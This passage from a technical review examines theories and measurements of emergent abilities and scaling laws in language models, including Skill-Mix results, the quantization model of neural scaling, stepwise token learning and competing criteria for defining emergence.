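where c is the average number of links per skill. At 1.5 links γ is 58%, at two it is 80% and at three 94%. If a task needs four skills, the chance that all of them are in the large component is γ⁴, which rises from 12% to 40% to 78% over the same range. Nayak and Varshney use this quantity as a lower limit on accuracy, and their accuracy curve for tasks drawn from a single level is close to a vertical step.

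A benchmark that mixes skills from many levels averages many such steps and gives a smoother rise. If its skills cluster at a few separate levels, the curve has several rises with plateaus between them, so a plateau may be followed by another rise. The model is hard to refute because it can produce a jump, a gentle slope or a staircase, depending on a distribution of skill levels that nobody has measured. Nayak and Varshney derive the rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which Arora and Goyal assume, but they don't test the chaining of links on a real language model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adopts a similar network of texts, concepts and skills, also as a theoretical device.

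### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of skill tuples in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They then gave models random combinations of k skills and a topic, and asked for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that illustrated all the skills and addressed the topic. GPT-4 graded the answers. To get full marks, a text had to illustrate every skill, stay on topic, keep to the length limit and make sense. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted.

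| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

The ranking of the models broadly supports the idea that larger models can combine more skills. Only Meta's LLaMA-2 models can be compared by size, because they share a training set. The doubling rule seems to fail for them if only parameters are considered. The largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so it should do at least as well with four skills as the smallest does with two, but it scored 0% and the smallest scored 5%. However, the training data did not grow with the models. With the Chinchilla constants and Meta's two trillion training tokens, the largest model's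 excess loss would be only about 30% lower, and the rule would predict an increase from two skills to roughly three. The smallest model's 5% with two skills should then be compared with the largest model's 2% with three. Each score is based on 100 combinations, so the difference is too small to count against the theory.

Skill-Mix also differs from the theory in requiring models to write, whereas the theory covers only answering questions about texts. Because the grader marks each skill separately, Skill-Mix can show the product effect that is hidden in Arora and Goyal's accounting. GPT-4 earned 96% of the skill points with two skills and 84% with six, but its rate of full marks fell from 94% to 29%. Since 0.84 to the sixth power is about 0.35, applying an all-or-nothing rule to skill scores that changed little explains most of the fall.

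Yu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was producing combinations absent from its training data. If p is the average frequency of a skill, q the average frequency of a topic, k the number of skills combined and M the number of sentences in the training data, then at most a fraction p^k × q × M of the possible combinations could have appeared in that data. They removed the most common skills, deducted points for naming a skill outright, and estimated the frequencies from a public dataset. The limit was 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% with five skills and 8% with six, so some of its correct answers must have been new combinations.

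The result for six skills is much stronger than the one for five. Zhao and colleagues put the five-skill limit at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens, and GPT-4's corpus may have been larger, which would eliminate the margin. To eliminate the margin for six skills, the corpus would have to be about eighty times as large as Yu and colleagues assumed. Both estimates treat skills as occurring independently, which Yu and colleagues verified only for pairs. If certain groups of six skills often occur together, more of the combinations will have been in the training data than estimated.

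### Training on combinations

Fine-tuning, like scale, can increase the number of skills a model can combine. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4, each illustrating one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested whether the models could combine other skills, such as logic and physical reasoning, which the fine-tuning texts had illustrated only one at a time. With three of these held-out skills, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model earned full marks 37% of the time, up from 4%, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model 49% of the time, up from 8%. Mistral's score on five skills rose from 1% to 13%, although the fine-tuning texts combined at most three.

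That last result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations with no more skills than a training text contains. Grading by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern, so the improvement was not just due to GPT-4 favouring texts that resembled its own. Consistent with one of the theory's predictions, a LLaMA-2 model trained on 8,000 texts, including some with three skills, scored 11% on combining four skills, while one trained on about 10,000 texts with only one or two skills scored 1%.

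In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 only on texts with one skill. Its score on single held-out skills rose from 46% to 87%, but its score on combining three rose only from 4% to 5%. This limits what one can infer from Arora and Goyal's theory, though it doesn't contradict it, because they never measure skills in isolation. A developer who sees a model master skills one at a time has little reason to expect it to combine them.

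Later experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Models that practised single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while models that practised sequences improved at both. He, Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to compounding errors, since an early mistake corrupts every later step, and partly to intermediate states that practice on single operations may never cover.

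In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen chains of two during fine-tuning. Without that earlier training, the model gained nothing, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper notes an unresolved conflict with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. Once a model has some experience of combining skills, it can learn to solve longer combinations than those it trained on. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. Within 32 attempts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six.

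Examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for such training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping the order of words, and some examples of both at once. Adding more examples of the simple tasks generally made the models worse at the combination, because they tended to perform only one of the tasks.

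*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared the effects of the amount and variety of training data in image models. Accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on feature combinations absent from training. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a wider range of combinations helped. This fits Nayak and Varshney's network, in which new links come from skills occurring together, somewhat better than a rule that depends on loss alone. It also means that the factor of ten in Arora and Goyal's rule, like Wei and colleagues' thresholds, should shift with the training data.

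## Single units of knowledge, learned or not learned

Arora and Goyal prove that a guarantee about most skills improves smoothly, which leaves open whether each skill does. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, each of which a model has either learned or not. They call these units quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve, so smooth scaling laws and sudden new abilities could have the same explanation.

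### Three hypotheses and a power law

The explanation combines three hypotheses, which Michaud and colleagues describe as informal conjectures:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, each either learned or not learned, and a model's performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model therefore has the same quanta as a smaller one, plus some from further down the list.
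3. The frequencies with which quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least used. By the third hypothesis, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction uses quantum k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that every prediction uses exactly one quantum, and that its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. By the second hypothesis, a model with n quanta has the first n, so its average loss is

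L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

A model with every quantum would have a loss of a, so the rest is excess loss. For large n, an integral approximates the sum, and

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The excess loss therefore falls as n^−α. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for one family of language models. At that value, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the excess loss by about 17%, and halving it requires about 4,200 times as many. The table gives the excess loss as a share of the excess loss of a model with no quanta.

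| Quanta learned (n) | Excess loss left | Predictions that use the nth quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 44% | 1 in 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 in 3.3 million |

When a model learns the 1,000th quantum, the loss on the predictions that need it drops from b to a in one step. But those predictions are so rare that the average excess loss falls by less than a hundredth of one percent.

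The values of a and b can differ between quanta. Michaud and colleagues also work out cases in which rarer quanta start from a higher loss, and the result is still a power law, in one case with a small logarithmic correction. The third hypothesis matters much more. If each quantum were half as common as the one before, learning each new quantum would halve the excess loss, and there would be no power law.

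The assumption that quanta arrive all at once contributes less than one might expect. Suppose instead that a model learns every quantum gradually, so that a fraction f(k/n) of the avoidable loss on quantum k remains, where n now measures how far down the list the model has got. With x = k/n, the excess loss is roughly

(b − a) × n^−α × ∫ x^−(α+1) f(x) dx / ζ(α+1)

If the model has almost completely learned the most common quanta, the integral is a constant, so the exponent is still α. A power law in the loss is therefore compatible with the hypothesis about frequencies, but it isn't evidence that anything is discrete.

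### From quanta to parameters and data

A scaling law relates loss to parameters or data, so the theory needs a way to convert these into a number of quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times the quanta, and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. The number of quanta it can learn from D examples then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), which gives a smaller exponent, α/(α+1). They get the same exponent for training steps by assuming that a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn.

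The Chinchilla formula offers a rough check. Its exponent for parameters is 0.34, so Michaud and colleagues' model predicts an exponent for data of about 0.25. The fitted value is 0.28, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.34. But when Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies, they found the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

The theory also suggests a way to forecast abilities from how often a skill would help predict the training text. With α at 0.083, a skill ten times rarer than another should need a network about 8.4 times as large. Nobody can yet measure these frequencies for most skills, so such forecasts remain possible only in principle.

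Some later arguments assume the theory without testing whether quanta exist. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint law in which parameters and data together determine how many quanta a model learns, whereas Michaud and colleagues treat them as separate bottlenecks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues that a more expressive architecture should scale better because it can learn more quanta on the same budget.

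### Monogenic and polygenic predictions

The derivation assumes that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues borrow the term from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene. As the model grows, the loss on a monogenic prediction should drop once, at the scale where the model learns the relevant quantum. The loss on a polygenic prediction, which depends on several quanta, should drop several times, and with enough quanta the drops may look like a gradual decline.

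These terms describe single predictions, such as the first digit of a sum, not whole abilities or benchmarks. Michaud and colleagues' theory implies that a whole task should improve abruptly if it depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the order of learning, and gradually if its quanta are widely spread in that order.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* explains emergence without defining it, but its explanation implies a definition in which an ability is emergent if its predictions all depend on the same single quantum. The ability emerges at the scale where models first have that quantum. Unlike the threshold account, this monogenic account doesn't need a chance level or a pass mark, but it does need a way to identify quanta, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an ability meets the definition.

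### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to satisfy it. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of random bits and must determine whether a few particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones, without being told which bits matter. They created 500 of these subtasks, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100, and added a marker to each input to show which subtask applied. They set α to 0.4, so that the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the least common about one in 17,000.

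They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. The same happened when they varied the number of neurons or training examples instead of the training time. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

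The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Part of the reason is that learning time rose less steeply for rare subtasks than expected, as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this alone would raise the prediction only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains some of the rest, since the loss can reach zero once a network has learned all 500. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, also reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for steps.

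The experiment shows that many sudden gains can produce a smooth scaling law, but it gives little evidence that language works this way, because the researchers divided the data into separate subtasks themselves.

### Ten million tokens

For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. They measured the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on each of about 10 million tokens of unseen text.

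The mean loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The measurement excludes the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. This exponent describes the total mean loss, while the theory is about excess loss. The Chinchilla formula, which separates out the excess loss, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. With that exponent, ten times as many quanta would cut the excess loss by 54% instead of 17%.

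On some tokens the loss dropped at one scale, but on most it improved at several. If the theory is right, most predictions in ordinary text are polygenic, and the assumption behind the derivation fails for them. Unlike in the parity experiment, the losses also didn't fall into two groups, learned and unlearned. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but they added little to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

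Even the sharpest drops in these curves could be abrupt steps or fairly steep slopes, because neighbouring Pythia models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

### Clusters of gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find individual quanta. Their method uses gradients, which describe how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each parameter. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, computed the angle between every pair of gradients, and grouped the tokens with a clustering algorithm.

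Many of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, which looks like a general skill. Most clusters involved predicting the same token, though usually for a consistent reason. For instance, in a model trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a".

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law of the third hypothesis. For an exponent of 0.083, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues call the result encouraging but quite imprecise.

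This is a weak test. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so a tenfold increase in quanta could cut the excess loss by 9% to 64%. The slope of −1.34 implied by the Chinchilla exponent fits at least as well as the expected one. They measured the slope between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters, which contain few tokens. Even if the model had only 1,000 quanta, the expected power law would put about a dozen of the 10,000 tokens in the 100th cluster and one in the 1,000th. When they applied the method to the parity problems, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1.

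Clustering also assumes the discrete skills it is meant to find. The algorithm assigns each token to exactly one group, as if every prediction were monogenic, and it would produce groups even if the underlying skills had no clear boundaries.

### What would count against discreteness

Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that a smooth process might explain gradual curves more simply than many hidden steps would.

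No single scaling curve can contradict the hypothesis, because a token whose loss drops once counts as monogenic and a token whose loss declines steadily counts as polygenic. Suppose the loss on a token falls from 3 to 0 because of ten quanta worth 0.3 each, evenly spread over the range of Pythia sizes. The losses of seven models would form almost a straight line, as they would if there were no quanta. For polygenic tokens, the hypothesis is testable only if something other than the loss curve identifies the quanta.

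Tokens that look monogenic offer a better test. Michaud and colleagues had one training run for each model size, so they warn that a sharp drop could be noise. They suggest training several runs per size with different seeds and checking whether the mean loss falls smoothly. But the mean could fall smoothly even if each run were all-or-nothing, as long as the share of successful runs rose with size. The distribution of losses across runs is more informative, and later studies with many seeds have examined it. If learning is discrete and the mean loss on a token is halfway between its old and new levels, about half the runs should be near each level. If most runs were near the middle instead, that would count against discreteness.

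A learning curve could also provide such evidence. If the loss on an apparently monogenic token fell gradually, no matter how closely spaced the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) were, the model would have partly learned a supposedly indivisible unit.

The second hypothesis could fail independently, since larger networks may learn different things rather than more things. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) builds on the work of Michaud and colleagues but describes training as movement between whole algorithms. One network, for example, first memorised the answers to sums and later switched to a general method. Here the new ability replaces an old one, so counting quanta would miss the change.

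### Single tokens in larger models

The largest later test appears in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, which covers over 110 training runs on real text as well as its synthetic task. The models had up to 6 billion parameters and the longest run used 300 billion tokens. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

loss(x) ≈ final level + drop × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(x − τ))))

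Here x is the position along the axis, τ is the learning time, when the token's loss is halfway through its drop, and λ is the steepness. The curves fitted well, and the drops had similar shapes once the researchers lined them up by learning time. Using the distribution of learning times and one average shape, they could closely reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. This worked whether the axis was training steps, amount of data (1 to 35 billion tokens) or model size (60 models).

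In the examples they show, the loss on a token dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds, which makes noise a less likely explanation. They also used the learning times to give more weight to text whose tokens a model was about to learn, and the loss on unseen text fell 11% faster.

This is good evidence that models learn different tokens at different times. It is weaker evidence for indivisible units, since a discrete gain would need an infinite λ, and the fitted drops have a measurable width. The fitted curve can also represent only one drop. It captures the main drop even for a token that improves several times, so the good fits don't show that most tokens are monogenic. Gradual gains, like sudden ones, can also add up to a power law, as the integral above shows.

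Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) address polygenic tokens in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Over a short stretch of training, the change in a token's loss is roughly a sum over directions in parameter space. Each direction contributes the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance the model moved along it. Kangaslahti et al. therefore drew a separate loss curve for each direction and grouped the tokens whose curves changed together. If different skills correspond to different directions, this splits a polygenic token into simpler parts.

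They tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves distinguished the positions of the digits but did not isolate carrying. In the best cluster from the ordinary curves, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best cluster from the separated curves. So predicting even one digit of a sum seems to depend on at least two things that the model learns separately. In a model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, they found clusters for grammatical patterns such as a noun phrase that renames the one before it.

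Some of the separated curves change suddenly where the ordinary ones look smooth. But Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where improvement accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The definition can therefore identify when a breakthrough starts, but it can't establish that the change was abrupt. They acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts, and that their method requires a lot of resources for large models because it needs very frequent checkpoints.

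### Abrupt growth without indivisible units

Michaud and colleagues assumed sudden learning without deriving it from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied a derivation for the parity problems. They gave a simplified model the solution to each subtask in advance, so that it only had to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. If r is the strength as a fraction of its final value and r₀ its value at the start, then after time t

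r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c × p_k × t))

where p_k is the frequency of the subtask and c is a constant.

The larger each number is, the faster the other grows, so both barely grow while they are small and then speed up. In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a one-layer model, which starts improving immediately and then slows down.

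The unit of time here is 1/(c × p_k). If r₀ is one thousandth, the skill takes 4.7 units to reach 10% of its full strength and another 4.4 to go from 10% to 90%. If r₀ is one millionth, it takes 11.6 units to reach 10% but still only 4.4 to go from there to 90%, so the rise looks more sudden only because it follows a longer wait.

After calibration on a single subtask, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would learn each of five subtasks. Its scaling exponents also match those in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. But its skills are learned gradually, with r passing through every value between absent and present. At least for the parity problems, one can therefore explain both the sudden gains and the scaling law without indivisible units. The model's designers still built in the assumption that knowledge divides into separate skills.

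### Quanta that build on one another

Some skills are much easier to learn after others, and Liu and colleagues object that the quanta model, which treats skills as separate, largely ignores these dependencies. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the model to include them. In the revised version, the time a network needs to learn a quantum is proportional to the quantum's difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the data require it. For example, computing x⁸ is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. A network can therefore learn a rare quantum before a common one if it already knows what the rare one builds on.

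They first trained a network on 64 independent parity problems. The mean loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a single problem typically did. They then made each task combine two parities, one specific to the task and one shared among tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise.

In this setup, the loss on a polygenic prediction can be calculated exactly. A network that has learned neither parity does best by always giving the answer 1 a probability of three quarters, for a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it learns the task's own parity, the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that parity is 1, so the average loss is half a bit. In the experiment, the loss on one task paused near half a bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

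Another result complicates the idea of an indivisible unit. When the combined tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones they could build on, networks learned the simpler tasks first. When the combined tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a shortcut. The same task may thus be two quanta under one data mixture and a single quantum under another. Quanta would then depend on the training recipe, as the thresholds of Wei and colleagues do.

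Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a small transformer that learned to write numbers such as 346 in English words. They extracted 13 candidate units from its checkpoints and built a simplified network from them. This network chose the same next word as the original about 85% of the time. The original model tended to learn the less common units later, as the theory predicts. However, the task follows a short list of known rules, and the researchers have not tested the framework on ordinary language or checked whether the same units recur in different training runs.

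### Why small models lose rare skills

In the original theory, small networks lack rare quanta because they don't have enough capacity to learn them all. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) finds that forgetting is also part of the reason. A small network may be able to represent a rare skill, but updates from common tasks overwrite what it has learned before the next example of that skill arrives.

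The analysis begins with a mixture of simple regression tasks, each with many features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the amount of loss the feature removes, and the best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and that in both tasks the jth feature removes loss in proportion to 1/j². A network of width nine then keeps only features of the common task. At width ten, it also keeps the first feature of the rare task, which removes 61% of the loss on that task, but it doesn't keep the second until width 21. Each feature is either learned or not learned, as quanta are, while the loss on the rare task falls in several steps as width grows.

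Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with artificial tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and another was modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also did well on pairs of symbols they hadn't seen in training. Updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task in the model with 20 million parameters, but the overlap was close to zero in the model with a billion.

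The timing of the examples mattered too. When the researchers inserted them in larger batches at longer intervals, the models learned the task less well, although the total number of examples was the same. This counts against the rule that a model learns a quantum once it has seen a fixed number of examples. It also suggests that showing a small model the rare task more often could be an alternative to building a larger one. Huang and colleagues don't claim to explain scaling completely, and they tested neither the largest language models nor extreme task frequencies.

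## Emergence fixed by a measurable criterion

The monogenic account can't classify an ability until someone has identified the quanta behind it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that in a large model. An operational account starts from the measurement instead. It specifies a score, an axis and a cut-off, and the emergence point is the place on the axis where the score first passes the cut-off. For a learning curve, if a(t) is the accuracy at training step t and θ is the cut-off, then

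t* = the smallest measured t for which a(t) > θ

Anyone who has the scores and the cut-off will arrive at the same t*. Wei and colleagues also require an ability to be absent and then present, but they leave readers to judge what counts as present. However, t* doesn't show how the score reached the cut-off or whether anything abrupt happened inside the network. A model whose score rises from 49% to 51% passes a 50% cut-off, and so does one whose score rises from 0% to 90% in a single step.

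The score can be accuracy on a benchmark or the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Other definitions are only partly operational. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) requires performance on several tasks to improve nonlinearly at the same time and the model to have learned some underlying structure, but it deliberately does not define "structure" formally.

### The first checkpoint above 80%

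Liu and colleagues studied the order in which models learn tasks rather than how abruptly they learn them, so a fixed cut-off suited their purpose. They tested each model on 53 simple and 38 composite tasks, scored by exact match, at about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion training tokens. They counted a task as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%, though one of their charts uses 50%. They then ranked the tasks by emergence point in each model and compared every pair of models by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

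The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying emerged first, followed by simple changes such as putting a word in capitals, then changes of grammatical form, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Many of the composite tasks emerged late or not at all.

Liu and colleagues report nine models and 45 pairs, but nine models make only 36 pairs. The other nine pairs come from a tenth model in their correlation table, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Leaving it out would raise the mean correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

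The agreement depends partly on model size. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with one billion parameters, has a correlation of 0.92 with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion, but only 0.80 and 0.72 with the two larger OLMo-2 models. The correlations also depend on which tasks the models fail. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in joint last place, and tasks that involved reversing a word usually scored zero throughout. Models that fail the same tasks therefore get a higher correlation, even if they learn the others in different orders.

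In 54 of the 76 composite cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. If a task and its two parts emerged in random order, without ties, the task would come last only a third of the time. There are only 38 composite tasks, so each may have been counted twice. All three cases in which a composite task emerged before both of its parts involved giving the first letter of a word.

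Two things make the 71% less impressive. "No earlier" includes ties, which are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. The 80% cut-off also favours this order. Suppose a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, independently. Both operations have passed the cut-off, but the model gets the combination right only 72% of the time, so the combination has not yet "emerged". It will pass once accuracy on each operation reaches about 89%, even if the model learns nothing about combining them.

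### A cut-off relative to the best score

Liu and colleagues also tried a relative cut-off, under which a task emerges when the model first reaches a given fraction of its own best score on that task. Agreement between models then dropped substantially. If the fraction is 80%, the task emerges at a score of 8% for a weak model whose best score is 10%, but at 76% for a strong model whose best score is 95%.

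Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation, though they add that a strong model may never meet the relative criterion. That can't be right, because every model has reached 80% of its best score by the time it reaches that score. But a strong model that keeps improving may meet the criterion very late.

They suggest that a fixed cut-off, set above chance, roughly marks the point at which the computation for a task starts to work, perhaps because a circuit for it has formed. They have some evidence linking learning curves to the network's internals: they predicted the learning curve of a held-out composite task from those of tasks with similar internal representations, with a mean R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. But similar tasks could have similar curves without any circuit forming at 80%, or at any other particular score. The 50% cut-off in their chart is also not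 above chance for their yes-or-no questions, since a model that always answered "yes" could reach it.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, keep the form of Wei and colleagues' definition but replace model size with pretraining loss. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their experiments, a model has an ability if it scores above random guessing.

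Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and a checkpoint was tested about every 43 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually climbed. At that loss, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token is 11%.

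The four benchmarks that share a threshold form two similar pairs: MMLU and a set of Chinese exam questions, and a set of grade-school maths problems and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues still consider the four so different that they find the shared threshold surprising. They suspect that difficulty separates these four from the rest, because a reading-comprehension test with much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU improved from the start.

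A threshold in the loss helps to explain why thresholds in size move. With the scaling law for a fixed amount of data, the loss is below a threshold η when

N > N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

More training data lowers L∞, the loss that even a very large model would have on that amount of data, so a smaller network can reach the same loss. By the Chinchilla law, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens has about the same loss as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. If an ability emerged at that loss, someone who compared models by size alone would see two emergence points, at 1.3 billion and 10 billion parameters, although on this account there is only one.

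Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and the Chinese exams with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the improvement still began at about the same loss. This counts against the idea that all-or-nothing grading produced the flat stretch. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they point out that this need not mean progress on the task. Their version adds up the squared errors on all the options, so a model that always assigns 100% probability to one of four options, and is right a quarter of the time, scores 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets a better score, 0.75, although it is no more able to identify the correct answer. The curves bend and then climb gradually, so they support a threshold but not a sudden jump.

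### What a loss threshold depends on

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 holds only for one body of text, one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one architecture. For example, a passage with a total loss of 500 has a loss of 2.0 per token if the tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and 2.5 if the tokenizer cuts it into 200, although the model may predict the passage equally well in both cases.

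Du and colleagues observed that a model's loss also varies from document to document, so its average loss depends on which documents a developer includes. A loss threshold from one laboratory therefore may not hold at another.

Berti and colleagues add two limits. First, Du and colleagues' models span only about two orders of magnitude in size, so the pattern may not hold beyond that range. Second, Elhady and colleagues (2025), who studied models adapted to a new language by further pretraining, found two models with matching perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but very different emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that suggests how this could happen. Models memorised almost nothing from a small set of fact-dense texts when it made up too little of the training mixture, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Since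 such texts hardly affect the average loss, two models could have nearly the same loss even if only one had memorised the facts.

Loss remains a convenient axis within a single recipe, and Snell and colleagues used it for their forecasts. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports that their predicted emergence points fell within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. That margin can represent a large difference in compute. By the Chinchilla law, a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs about four times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1.

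### Distance from a straight line

To test for emergence, O'Brien and colleagues plot a model family's scores against parameter count, fit a straight line, and measure how far the scores lie from it. If the average distance exceeds 0.10, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, they call the ability emergent. They chose this tolerance beforehand by finding a value that roughly separated smooth curves from emergent ones in a set they had made up. Because they define emergence for a combination of model, task, metric and prompt, whether a family meets the criterion on a task can depend on the prompt.

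They applied the test to four CodeGen models, which write code and range from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters. The tasks were fixing bugs, translating between programming languages and writing short descriptions of code changes, with 100 cases each. They found no evidence of emergence in any of the three tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues' worked example is a bug-fixing test with exact-match scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1%. They mistakenly use the line fitted for a last score of 10%, which gives an average distance of 0.032 instead of about 0.001, but the verdict is the same either way. Even the largest model could hardly do this task, so the ability might still appear in a bigger one, and they limit their conclusions to the sizes they tested.

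More seriously, the criterion would miss most jumps. Suppose the four models had scored 0, 0, 0 and 80%. The average distance from the best line would be 0.096, so this would count as predictable, linear growth. The largest model is so far from the others on the axis that the line tilts to pass close to its score. The ability would count as emergent only if the last score exceeded 83%. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a second measure based on squared distances. With the formula they print, even a jump from 0 to 100% would stay within the tolerance.

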